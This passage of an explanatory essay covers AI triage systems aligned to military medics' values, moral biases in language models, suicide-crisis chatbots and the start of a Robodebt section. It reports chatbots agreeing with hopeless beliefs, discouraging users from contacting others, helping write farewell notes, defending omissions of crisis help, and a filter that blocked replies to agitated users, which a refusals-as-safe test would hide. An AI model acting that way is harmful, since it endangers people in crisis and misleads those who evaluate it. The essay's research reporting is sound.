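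The language model does not choose the patient. A short formula does that, by measuring how far each option's scores lie from the medic's profile:

distance = √[(score₁ − profile₁)² + (score₂ − profile₂)² + …]

The system picks the option with the smallest distance. Adams and colleagues argue that this makes the choice less vulnerable to the model's biases. Anyone can also inspect the scores, and the system can reuse them for a different medic without running the model again.

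Finally, the evaluators compute an alignment score, which compares the medic's decisions in the assessment with the system's. In its simplest form, the score could be the share of scenarios in which the two agree, so a system that matched a medic in nine of 12 scenarios would score 0.75.

### One triage choice, worked through

Suppose a fire breaks out at a fuel depot, and a medic called Reyes can do only one thing at a time. She could treat Dunn, a soldier from her own unit who started the fire by smoking next to the fuel and now lies safely behind a wall. She could treat Marsh, a soldier from another regiment who was hurt pulling people out and lies beside a burning truck. Or she could leave both men and search the next building, where someone may be trapped. Her colleague Holt, from the same unit, has a different profile. All the numbers are invented.

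| | Merit | Affiliation | Safety | Search | Distance from Reyes | Distance from Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes's profile | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | | |
| Holt's profile | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | | |
| Treat Dunn | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Treat Marsh | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Search the building | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

For Reyes and Marsh, the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares add to 0.18, and the square root is about 0.42. This is the smallest distance in her column, so a system aligned to Reyes treats Marsh. A system aligned to Holt treats Dunn.

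The table doesn't record how badly either man is hurt. If Dunn started to bleed heavily and the model's scores stayed the same, Reyes's system would still choose Marsh. The model's input describes the injuries, so they may change a score, but none of the four attributes measures medical urgency. A working system would have to account for urgency in some other way.

The formula can also turn a mild preference into a rule. Suppose a medic treats the less blameworthy of two patients six times in ten, which gives her a merit score of 0.6. If the two options always score 0.9 and 0.1 on merit, the system chooses the less blameworthy patient every time, because 0.6 is closer to 0.9. The system is more consistent than the medic, but it leaves out whatever made her decide differently in the other four cases.

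### How well the copying works

In the early tests by Hu and colleagues, the systems read a description of the attribute they were meant to follow. Without the description, the language model Llama 2 13B chose the option that matched the target about half the time. With the description and a vote over repeated answers, it matched 83 per cent of the time when the target was a high level of the attribute and 86 per cent when it was a low one. Another small model, Falcon 7B, hardly improved. The researchers wrote the scenarios to make it obvious to people which option went with which attribute, so real cases would probably be harder.

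McVay and colleagues later found that aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline on all four attributes. The same was true for combined profiles taken from actual participants, and with different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

Copying a clinician from examples of past decisions, without naming any attributes, has worked less well. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had three models decide which of two patients a busy doctor should see first, for 200 pairs. He measured their agreement with his own decisions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. After he showed the models 100 of his other decisions, agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These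 models are now old, and Kohane relied on one doctor's judgement, but his result suggests that naming the values behind a decision may help more than supplying many examples.

### What 64 military medics thought

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant took the attribute assessment and then saw decisions from a system aligned to a profile like their own, a system aligned to a very different profile, and the baseline. The participants rated how much they trusted each decision maker.

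Trust correlated only weakly with alignment, at 0.22 when the systems followed one attribute and 0.23 when they followed several. Alignment therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

The participants also had to say which system they would rather delegate to, and they chose the aligned one over the baseline 85 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation. One medic might give the aligned system 5 for trust and the baseline 4, while a warier colleague gives them 2 and 1. Both prefer the aligned system, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from how trusting they are.

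McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75, which is separate from the 85 per cent figure. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by this amount. For a medic evenly split between the two systems, a one-unit rise would increase the chance of choosing the aligned one from 50 to about 73 per cent.

A forced choice between two systems can't show whether a medic would delegate to either. DARPA originally planned a more demanding test, in which triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned system, a baseline and a human medic without knowing which was which, and say to whom they would delegate. The 85 per cent figure comes from a comparison with the baseline alone, so it doesn't show how the aligned system would compare with a trusted colleague.

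### Virtual reality, a British trial and cyber defence

The attribute assessment gives the medic a short list of options, which a real emergency doesn't. McVay and colleagues therefore tested people in a virtual-reality emergency, where they could move around and act more freely. The assessment predicted several of their actions, including the order in which they treated patients, their evacuation decisions and their reaction to a threat. The published slides do not give the size of these effects, so it is hard to tell how much of a medic's behaviour the profile predicts.

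The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the American methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics completed scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities were either like or unlike their own, and said whether they would delegate to it. Dstl told them only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. This stopped their general opinions of machines from affecting their answers, but it also meant that the trial measured trust in what appeared to be a colleague. Medics who know that software is making the decisions may be less willing to delegate.

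Dstl kept two of the four American attributes, merit and affiliation, and replaced the others with the patient's potential quality and quantity of life. A medic with the same views could therefore have quite different profiles in the two countries. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results.

DARPA had planned to move from small units to mass casualties in the second phase. That phase began in April 2025 and also covered cyber defence, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Disconnecting a hospital's server may stop an intruder from copying patient records, but it also prevents doctors from reading them. The software has to balance the data's confidentiality, availability and integrity.

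Kitware has also added a step that predicts which attributes matter in a given case. Small random differences in the model's scores on irrelevant attributes can change the ranking, and the risk grows with the number of attributes. If every option scored the same on an irrelevant attribute, that attribute would add the same amount under each square root and leave the ranking unchanged.

The target for this phase is 85 per cent, up from 60, but Kitware has described it in two ways. The account of the first phase describes it as the share of cases in which people prefer an aligned system to a baseline. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The second goal is far more ambitious, because someone could prefer the aligned system in 85 of 100 comparisons and still make all 100 decisions herself. The result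 from the 64 medics would meet the target under the first definition but has little bearing on the second.

Kitware calls the goal of this phase "human-off-the-loop" delegation. The person decides in advance to trust the system, and nobody approves its choices or watches it make them. Almost all human oversight happens before the first casualty arrives, when someone chooses the attributes, measures the profile and decides where the system may operate.

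### Whether a trusted decision is a good one

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes first-order decisions, such as which casualty to treat, from second-order decisions about who should choose, and places trust at the second level. A tired medic might sensibly delegate to a mediocre system because she has 20 other patients, so her choice reflects her situation as well as the system.

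In the Moment measures willingness to delegate partly because it assumes there is no right answer to measure against. But experts who disagree about the best option can still agree that some options are bad. An alignment score doesn't distinguish between a fair-minded medic and a prejudiced one. If Holt helps his friends first, he may well trust a system that does the same. The trust ratings also came only from medics, not from the casualties their decisions affect, and a wounded soldier from another regiment might not share Holt's trust in the system.

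Aligning a system closely with its reviewer's judgement can also make the review less useful. Suppose a medic and a system each misjudge ten casualties in every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will on average be right about nine of the ten casualties the system misjudges, and could correct those errors. If the system copies her so closely that it makes the same mistakes, she will correct none. The features that lead her to trust the system would then also keep her from noticing its errors.

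There is still a reasonable case for the programme. An unaligned language model also has moral leanings, which nobody chose. Copying a known medic at least makes the priorities explicit enough for other people to debate. Dstl suggests that an experienced medic's principles could guide others when there are too many casualties for her to see, and a decent copy of her judgement may be better than whatever else is available then.

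### The Geneva rule

For wounded soldiers, the law already settles part of what the programme treats as an open question. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it protects the enemy's wounded as well as one's own. A medic breaks this rule if she treats a patient first for being blameless, or for belonging to her unit, when someone else needs help more urgently.

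*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows how an aligned system could put a patient's moral merit ahead of medical need. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The baseline system treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. After the researchers align it to "moral desert", an earlier version of merit focus, it treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit". If the two patients were a wounded enemy soldier and the man he had attacked, the aligned system's choice would be unlawful.

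Measuring an attribute does not mean endorsing it, and researchers have good reason to find out whether medics favour their own side. McVay and colleagues say that alignment should adapt to the domain, the task and the user, rather than be "universal and static". They present this as a feature of the design and not as an answer to the Geneva objection, but it could serve as one, because an operator could switch off merit and affiliation on the battlefield and leave them on where no such rule applies.

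The reply works only if someone makes the change correctly. Setting Holt's affiliation score to zero would make his system count membership of the unit against Dunn, because the formula penalises options that are far from the profile in either direction. To ignore an attribute, the system has to leave it out of the sum. Without merit and affiliation, Holt's system still treats Dunn, now because he is lying in a safer place, and still ignores who is bleeding.

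A lawful version would rank casualties by urgency first and use the medic's profile only to break ties. Dstl's affiliation question is closer to this because it concerns patients with comparable injuries. But the convention does not support favouring one's own unit even between such patients, and personal safety would be easier to defend as a tie-breaker. Someone above the medic would have to set these limits, because a system that can adapt to any user could follow one who ignores the law.

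### Language models' bias towards inaction

The method uses a language model to score the options, so any moral bias in the model could affect the scores. One well-documented bias is a preference for doing nothing. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction more than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

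The researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training had neither. Companies train chatbots partly on what people rate as good answers, and this training seems to have made Llama's moral advice less consistent.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend could end its suffering. The friend either waits for the driver's word or will go ahead unless the driver stops him. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" when asked whether to have the friend do it, and "no" when asked whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times has accepted opposite outcomes in order to avoid acting. The results for five of the models were:

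| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Newer models did not always give better answers. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the five, although it is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4.3. Within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger of two models always showed less bias towards inaction. The percentages probably overstate how often the problem would arise in practice, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which different moral theories clash. On average, the five models chose inaction both times in 16.6 per cent of the selected pairs, but in only 7.5 per cent of a random sample from the wider pool. The researchers did not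 test people on the same dilemmas, so the figures can't show whether these models are worse than humans.

Across the eight models in the main experiment, telling the models to think step by step cut the rate of double inaction from 30 to 14 per cent, but raised the rate of acting both times from 6 to 14 per cent. Double inaction rose to 40 per cent when the researchers asked for a first answer and then the best case against it. Kitware's method resembles the step-by-step prompt in asking for a reason before a score, and it never asks the model for a yes or no. It may therefore avoid some of this bias, but only a test on its actual scores could confirm that.

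### Unequal weights on lives

Models may also value some people's lives above others'. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred exchange rates between lives from a model's choices, and found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. A triage system with such preferences could favour a patient because of nationality without being told to.

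Later work suggests that these weights are real but vary with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region or receiving a sum of money. They asked each question both on its own and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They then fitted a value to each outcome and compared the ratios between values across tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For example, an outcome worth twice as much as another in a school essay might be worth almost five times as much in a Reddit post.

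The models' broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, and it was mostly the finer comparisons that changed. This is a problem for triage, which consists largely of fine comparisons between one life and another. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's values changed the most with the task and those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B changed the least, so greater capability did not make the values steadier.

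In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rank countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task produced significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing the question. Older models could be much more sensitive to how a question was presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave Llama 2 7B dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all its apparent preferences.

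These results suggest that developers of a system like Kitware's could test it by describing the same casualties in a radio message, a written report and a training exercise, then checking whether the attribute scores change. If they do, the system's choice depends partly on the format of the description.

### Matching people and deciding well

A model that answers consistently could still give different answers from people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two well-known dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model that generates lengthy reasoning before it answers, 1,000 times each. When the question was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, 41.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were yes, compared with 99.2 per cent of o1-mini's. When the only way to save the larger group was to push a man off a footbridge, none of GPT-4o's answers were yes, compared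 with 40.1 per cent of o1-mini's. A developer who replaced one model with the other would change the moral advice as well as the quality of the reasoning.

Agreement with people is not a reliable test of quality either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models identify moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but do not act on it when they allocate scarce medical resources. This means they fail to copy human judgement, although on a battlefield their approach is closer to what the Geneva Convention requires. Most of these experiments also compare models with people's quick survey answers, and the same people might decide differently after hearing the arguments or meeting the patients.

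Considered judgement includes recognising when a choice is too close to call, and models seem poor at this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that several prominent models, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision when choosing between patients who needed a kidney, even when they could opt for a coin flip. Further training on a few examples often helped.

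Kitware's formula could provide a warning without any such training. When the two best options are almost equally far from the medic's profile, the system could pass the case to a person. In the depot example, the gap for Reyes is 0.23, and a designer could require a human decision whenever the gap falls below, say, 0.1. But this works only if a medic can be reached and has time to answer, and human-off-the-loop delegation is meant for situations where there may not be one.

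## Chatbots that answer people in suicidal crisis

A chatbot that answers people in suicidal crisis is also doing triage, but the hard part is estimating how much danger the person is in. It has only the words the person chooses to type, whereas a battlefield triage system receives a description of each casualty's injuries. The chatbot must also produce a reply and, in some products, start a process that brings in a human.

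### Who is on call at each step

The process begins with detection. Companies train the chatbot itself to respond to signs of danger, and some add a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories. Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, has both of these automatic layers (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, *Beyond Simulations*, 2026).

If the system detects distress, it may change its reply or pass the conversation to another model, but no human is on call at this point either. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

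Chatbots may show users in suicidal crisis the details of a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. People answer that line day and night, but they know nothing about the user's conversation with the chatbot unless the user contacts them.

Some products also send alerts. A parent who links an account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative to be alerted. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. When an automated monitor flags a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case and decides whether to send the contact a brief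 message, which mentions self-harm but quotes nothing from the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

The reviewer therefore oversees the alert but not the conversation. Someone in danger can keep reading replies that no person has approved while a reviewer decides whether to text a friend, who may be asleep. The friend is a volunteer who gets a link to expert guidance but no other training. The announcement includes no provision for reviewers to call emergency services, which ChatGPT may only encourage the user to contact.

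An alert can also fail before any reviewer sees it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, set up teenage ChatGPT accounts linked to parents and used them to discuss self-harm explicitly for up to an hour. The parents received no alerts, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice and may have taken place before all the parental controls were active.

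### More than a million people a week

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at 1.2 million people. ChatGPT now reportedly has more than a billion users. If they all use it weekly and the rate has not changed, the number would be about 1.5 million.

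To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often those signs appeared in real traffic. It warned that because the signs are so rare, small changes in method can change the result a lot. The estimate also reflects what people type rather than how much danger they are in, so it may include a novelist writing about suicide, and it leaves out anyone at risk who never mentions it.

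OpenAI also reported that a model update had made replies in these conversations an estimated 65 per cent less likely to fall short of the company's own standards. But the clinicians it asked to rate replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Replies at different levels of risk

Chatbots handle suicide questions at the lowest and highest levels of risk better than those in between. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* describes an October 2024 test in which researchers led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered the highest-risk ones. The chatbots did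 not meaningfully distinguish among the three intermediate levels, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*.

Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5 behaved roughly as one would hope, directly answering 62 per cent of medium-risk questions, 34 per cent of high-risk ones and none of the highest-risk ones. GPT-5.1 directly answered more of the high-risk questions (79 per cent) than the medium-risk ones (69 per cent). Ash gave no direct answers to high-risk questions, but it answered only 5 per cent of the very low-risk ones, where a direct answer would probably have done no harm. Several of the researchers, including Stamatis, work for Ash's maker.

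A single question is an artificial test because people in crisis usually talk for a while. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on the public versions of six products. A language model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or had moved on to a plan. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each reply for harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. The results for the four general-purpose chatbots were:

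| Chatbot | Fully recognised suicidal thoughts | Fully recognised a plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply unsafely. Grok recognised suicidal thoughts every time, yet most of its conversations contained repeated harm. The share of its conversations with five or more harmful behaviours rose from 65 per cent when the character only had thoughts of suicide to 100 per cent when the character also had a plan, while GPT-5.5's share fell from 23 to 10 per cent.

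The companion apps, designed for friendship or romance, did about as badly as Grok. Replika produced at least one harmful behaviour in 77 per cent of conversations, and three Character.AI personas, including one called "Therapist", did so in between 85 and 93 per cent. Even Claude, the safest product in the test, did so in 47 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on GPT-5.4's labelling. Six experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not how GPT-5.4 applied them to the transcripts. GPT-5.4 may also be biased towards GPT-5.5, since both are OpenAI models. That bias could explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5, but it would not easily explain the much larger gap between 10 and 83 per cent.

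*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures what the replies leave out. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good final reply should do in each, giving every item a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the share of the total weight it earns. Suppose a good reply in one conversation should acknowledge the danger (20), ask about immediate safety (15), name the right crisis service (10) and avoid lecturing (5). A reply that does everything except name the service scores 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent.

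The best of 25 models scored 88 per cent and the median model 71 per cent. The median model met 98 per cent of the criteria on not moralising and 95 per cent of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 70 per cent of those on practical help and 46 per cent of those on calming the situation. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one item of practical help 35 per cent of the time.

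The problem is less serious than that last figure suggests. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5 per cent offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and a person in crisis may not want to read 700 words. When the researchers showed models a reply that included the missing help, the models often still chose their own and generated arguments that the omission was right. Clinicians would need to judge whether it was.

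One product in the study had a filter that returned no reply in 7.5 per cent of conversations. It blocked 34 per cent of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but under 1 per cent of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored every missing reply as safe.

Other recent work also finds that chatbots have improved but still fall short in more serious cases. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models are far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). In *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026), four chatbots covered more of what clinical guidelines recommend for adolescents with moderate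 symptoms than for those with severe ones. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in some higher-risk ones.

### Why a compassionate reply can be a bad decision

These failures seem to conflict with evidence that people find AI replies unusually kind. In four experiments published in 2025, the psychologists Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked readers to compare AI and human replies to people who had described a personal experience. The readers rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and even when the readers knew which replies came from AI.

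The two findings are compatible because rating a reply's compassion means judging how it sounds, while judging risk means estimating how much danger the person seeking help is in. That estimate can be tested only against a clinician's assessment or what happened to the person afterwards.

Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they can't go on. One has just been through a breakup and wants to be heard, and the other has chosen a day to die. The chatbot sends both the same warm paragraph, without any questions about plans or safety. A panel of readers would give both replies the same high mark for compassion, although the paragraph may be a decent answer to the first person and is a dangerous one to the second.

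In tests that score these skills separately, some chatbots are better at responding kindly than at calming the situation or referring people to crisis help. In DistressBench, the median model met 85 per cent of the criteria for compassion, almost twice its rate for calming the situation. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested often listened without judgement, but referred users to crisis help only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the general-purpose chatbots.

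*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide can leave that person feeling dismissed and less likely to seek help. The person may not read a cold reply, even if it includes the right phone number.

### How many alerts would be false

Any system that alerts a person has to cope with how rare the danger is. Two numbers describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The share of alerts that are true also depends on prevalence, meaning how common the risk is:

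share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians read a random sample of 600 Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1 per cent). A language model that screened the same conversations flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2 per cent, but only six of its 11 alerts were true.

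ChatGPT's users are a more general population, and OpenAI estimated the prevalence among them at 0.15 per cent. The table uses that figure for two detectors, one with Ash's specificity and an invented, stricter one. The first has an assumed sensitivity of 90 per cent, because six cases are too few to show that it would catch everyone. The table also assumes that a review takes ten minutes and that each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on reviews, which allows 180 reviews a week.

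| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| People at risk flagged, per million users | 1,350 | 750 |
| People at risk missed, per million users | 150 | 750 |
| False alerts, per million users | 7,988 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 88% |
| Alerts a week for 800 million users | 7.5 million | 680,000 |
| Reviewers needed | about 41,500 | about 3,800 |

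The sensitive detector needs about as many reviewers as a small town has residents. The strict one needs less than a tenth as many but misses 600,000 at-risk users every week. Both columns understate the staff needed, since a one-hour target requires spare reviewers at night and at busy times.

OpenAI can manage with a small team partly because only some users nominate a contact. If 1 per cent did, the sensitive detector would need about 415 reviewers and the strict one about 38. OpenAI's detector is probably closer to the strict one, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of users would have counted far more than 0.15 per cent of them as at risk, unless the company corrected for its errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

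False alerts also tempt reviewers to stop believing alerts at all. With the sensitive detector, a reviewer could dismiss every alert unread and be right 86 per cent of the time. The caseworker in the rent example had the opposite problem and was likely to trust the system too much because it was usually right.

A chatbot can respond appropriately to some crises that its safety classifier misses. Out of 20,000 real conversations, Slingshot's process found 80 in which Ash's classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, and the classifier did not flag the code when it appeared alone. A clinician reading the whole conversation could work out what the code meant.

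### Privacy, and the people alerts may drive away

Many people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because it won't tell anyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who confided in an AI chatbot but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. An alert from the chatbot might have reached someone who could help her, but she might have told nobody at all if she had expected one.

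Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on quantities that nobody seems to have measured. Suppose that of 1,000 people at risk, alerts reach 500 and make a real difference to one in ten, so 50 benefit. Suppose also that fear of alerts stops 100 people from confiding in the chatbot, which would have steered a quarter of them towards help. Then 25 lose out, and the alerts do more good than harm. If 300 people stop confiding, 75 lose out, and the harm outweighs the good.

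False alerts also do harm. A stranger may read a private conversation, or a relative may receive a frightening message about someone who was writing a short story. Even an accurate alert to a parent may make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from violence at home.

OpenAI's scheme for adults answers much of the objection. Users choose whether to join and who their contact is, they are told that an alert may be sent, and the contact sees no transcript. The warning also gives users a chance to take back what they wrote, though they may be lying when they do. The main weakness is that the scheme can't alert anyone about a user who has nobody to nominate, and isolated people are among those who most need an alert. For children, the case for sending alerts without consent is stronger because parents already have a duty to protect them, but a reviewer should be able to choose another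 adult when the parent is the danger.

### The lawsuits

Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so the allegations were not proven in court.

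In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that 12 cases against OpenAI be coordinated. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the claims include that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it to please users at the expense of their safety. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a motion covering eight of the cases lists five deaths, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The coordination order does not settle whether the claims are valid. One open question is whether ChatGPT is a product, to which product liability law applies, or a "software based service", as OpenAI describes it.

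Several newer complaints allege that nobody warned the families of users who talked about suicide. Kristie Carrier's suit, filed in June 2026, alleges that her daughter Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis provider. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* counted at least 18 related cases in the coordinated proceeding by then. In October the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleged that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

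State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general each filed suit on 14 October (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

A family seeking damages for a death will generally have to show that the company's conduct helped cause it, which is difficult with suicide. But these cases have no moral crumple zone, because no caseworker or safety driver was present to take the blame. If the evidence shows that OpenAI's systems flagged a conversation and nobody looked at it, the company will struggle to argue that it could not have known.

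### What three states require

Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, counts three American states with laws on chatbots and mental health crises, two of which require a crisis protocol. In 2025, Illinois instead reserved therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with a client. The law applies to services offered as therapy, so it does little for a person who talks to a general-purpose chatbot.

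New York and California regulate companion chatbots directly. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California requires operators to have a protocol that includes such referrals and to publish it. The European Union's limits on emotion recognition would not prevent chatbots from detecting suicidal thoughts in typed messages, because the limits apply to biometric data such as faces and voices.

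Neither state requires a human to read the conversation or to be available when a detector raises an alarm. From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but this count won't measure how often people called the phone number a chatbot displayed.

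## Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts without proper human checks

To save money, Australia's government removed staff from its welfare debt checks. Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a program compared the earnings recipients had reported to the welfare office with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures did not match, the recipient had to explain the difference or face a debt.

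The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later investigated how this happened. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Department of Human Services ran both the scheme and Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In May 2015 the government announced a package of measures it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from income matching, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments.

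### How averaging produced a false debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. Employers, however, gave the tax office a total for each employee and only had to give the financial year as the period it covered. The program used income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in whatever period the employer had given.

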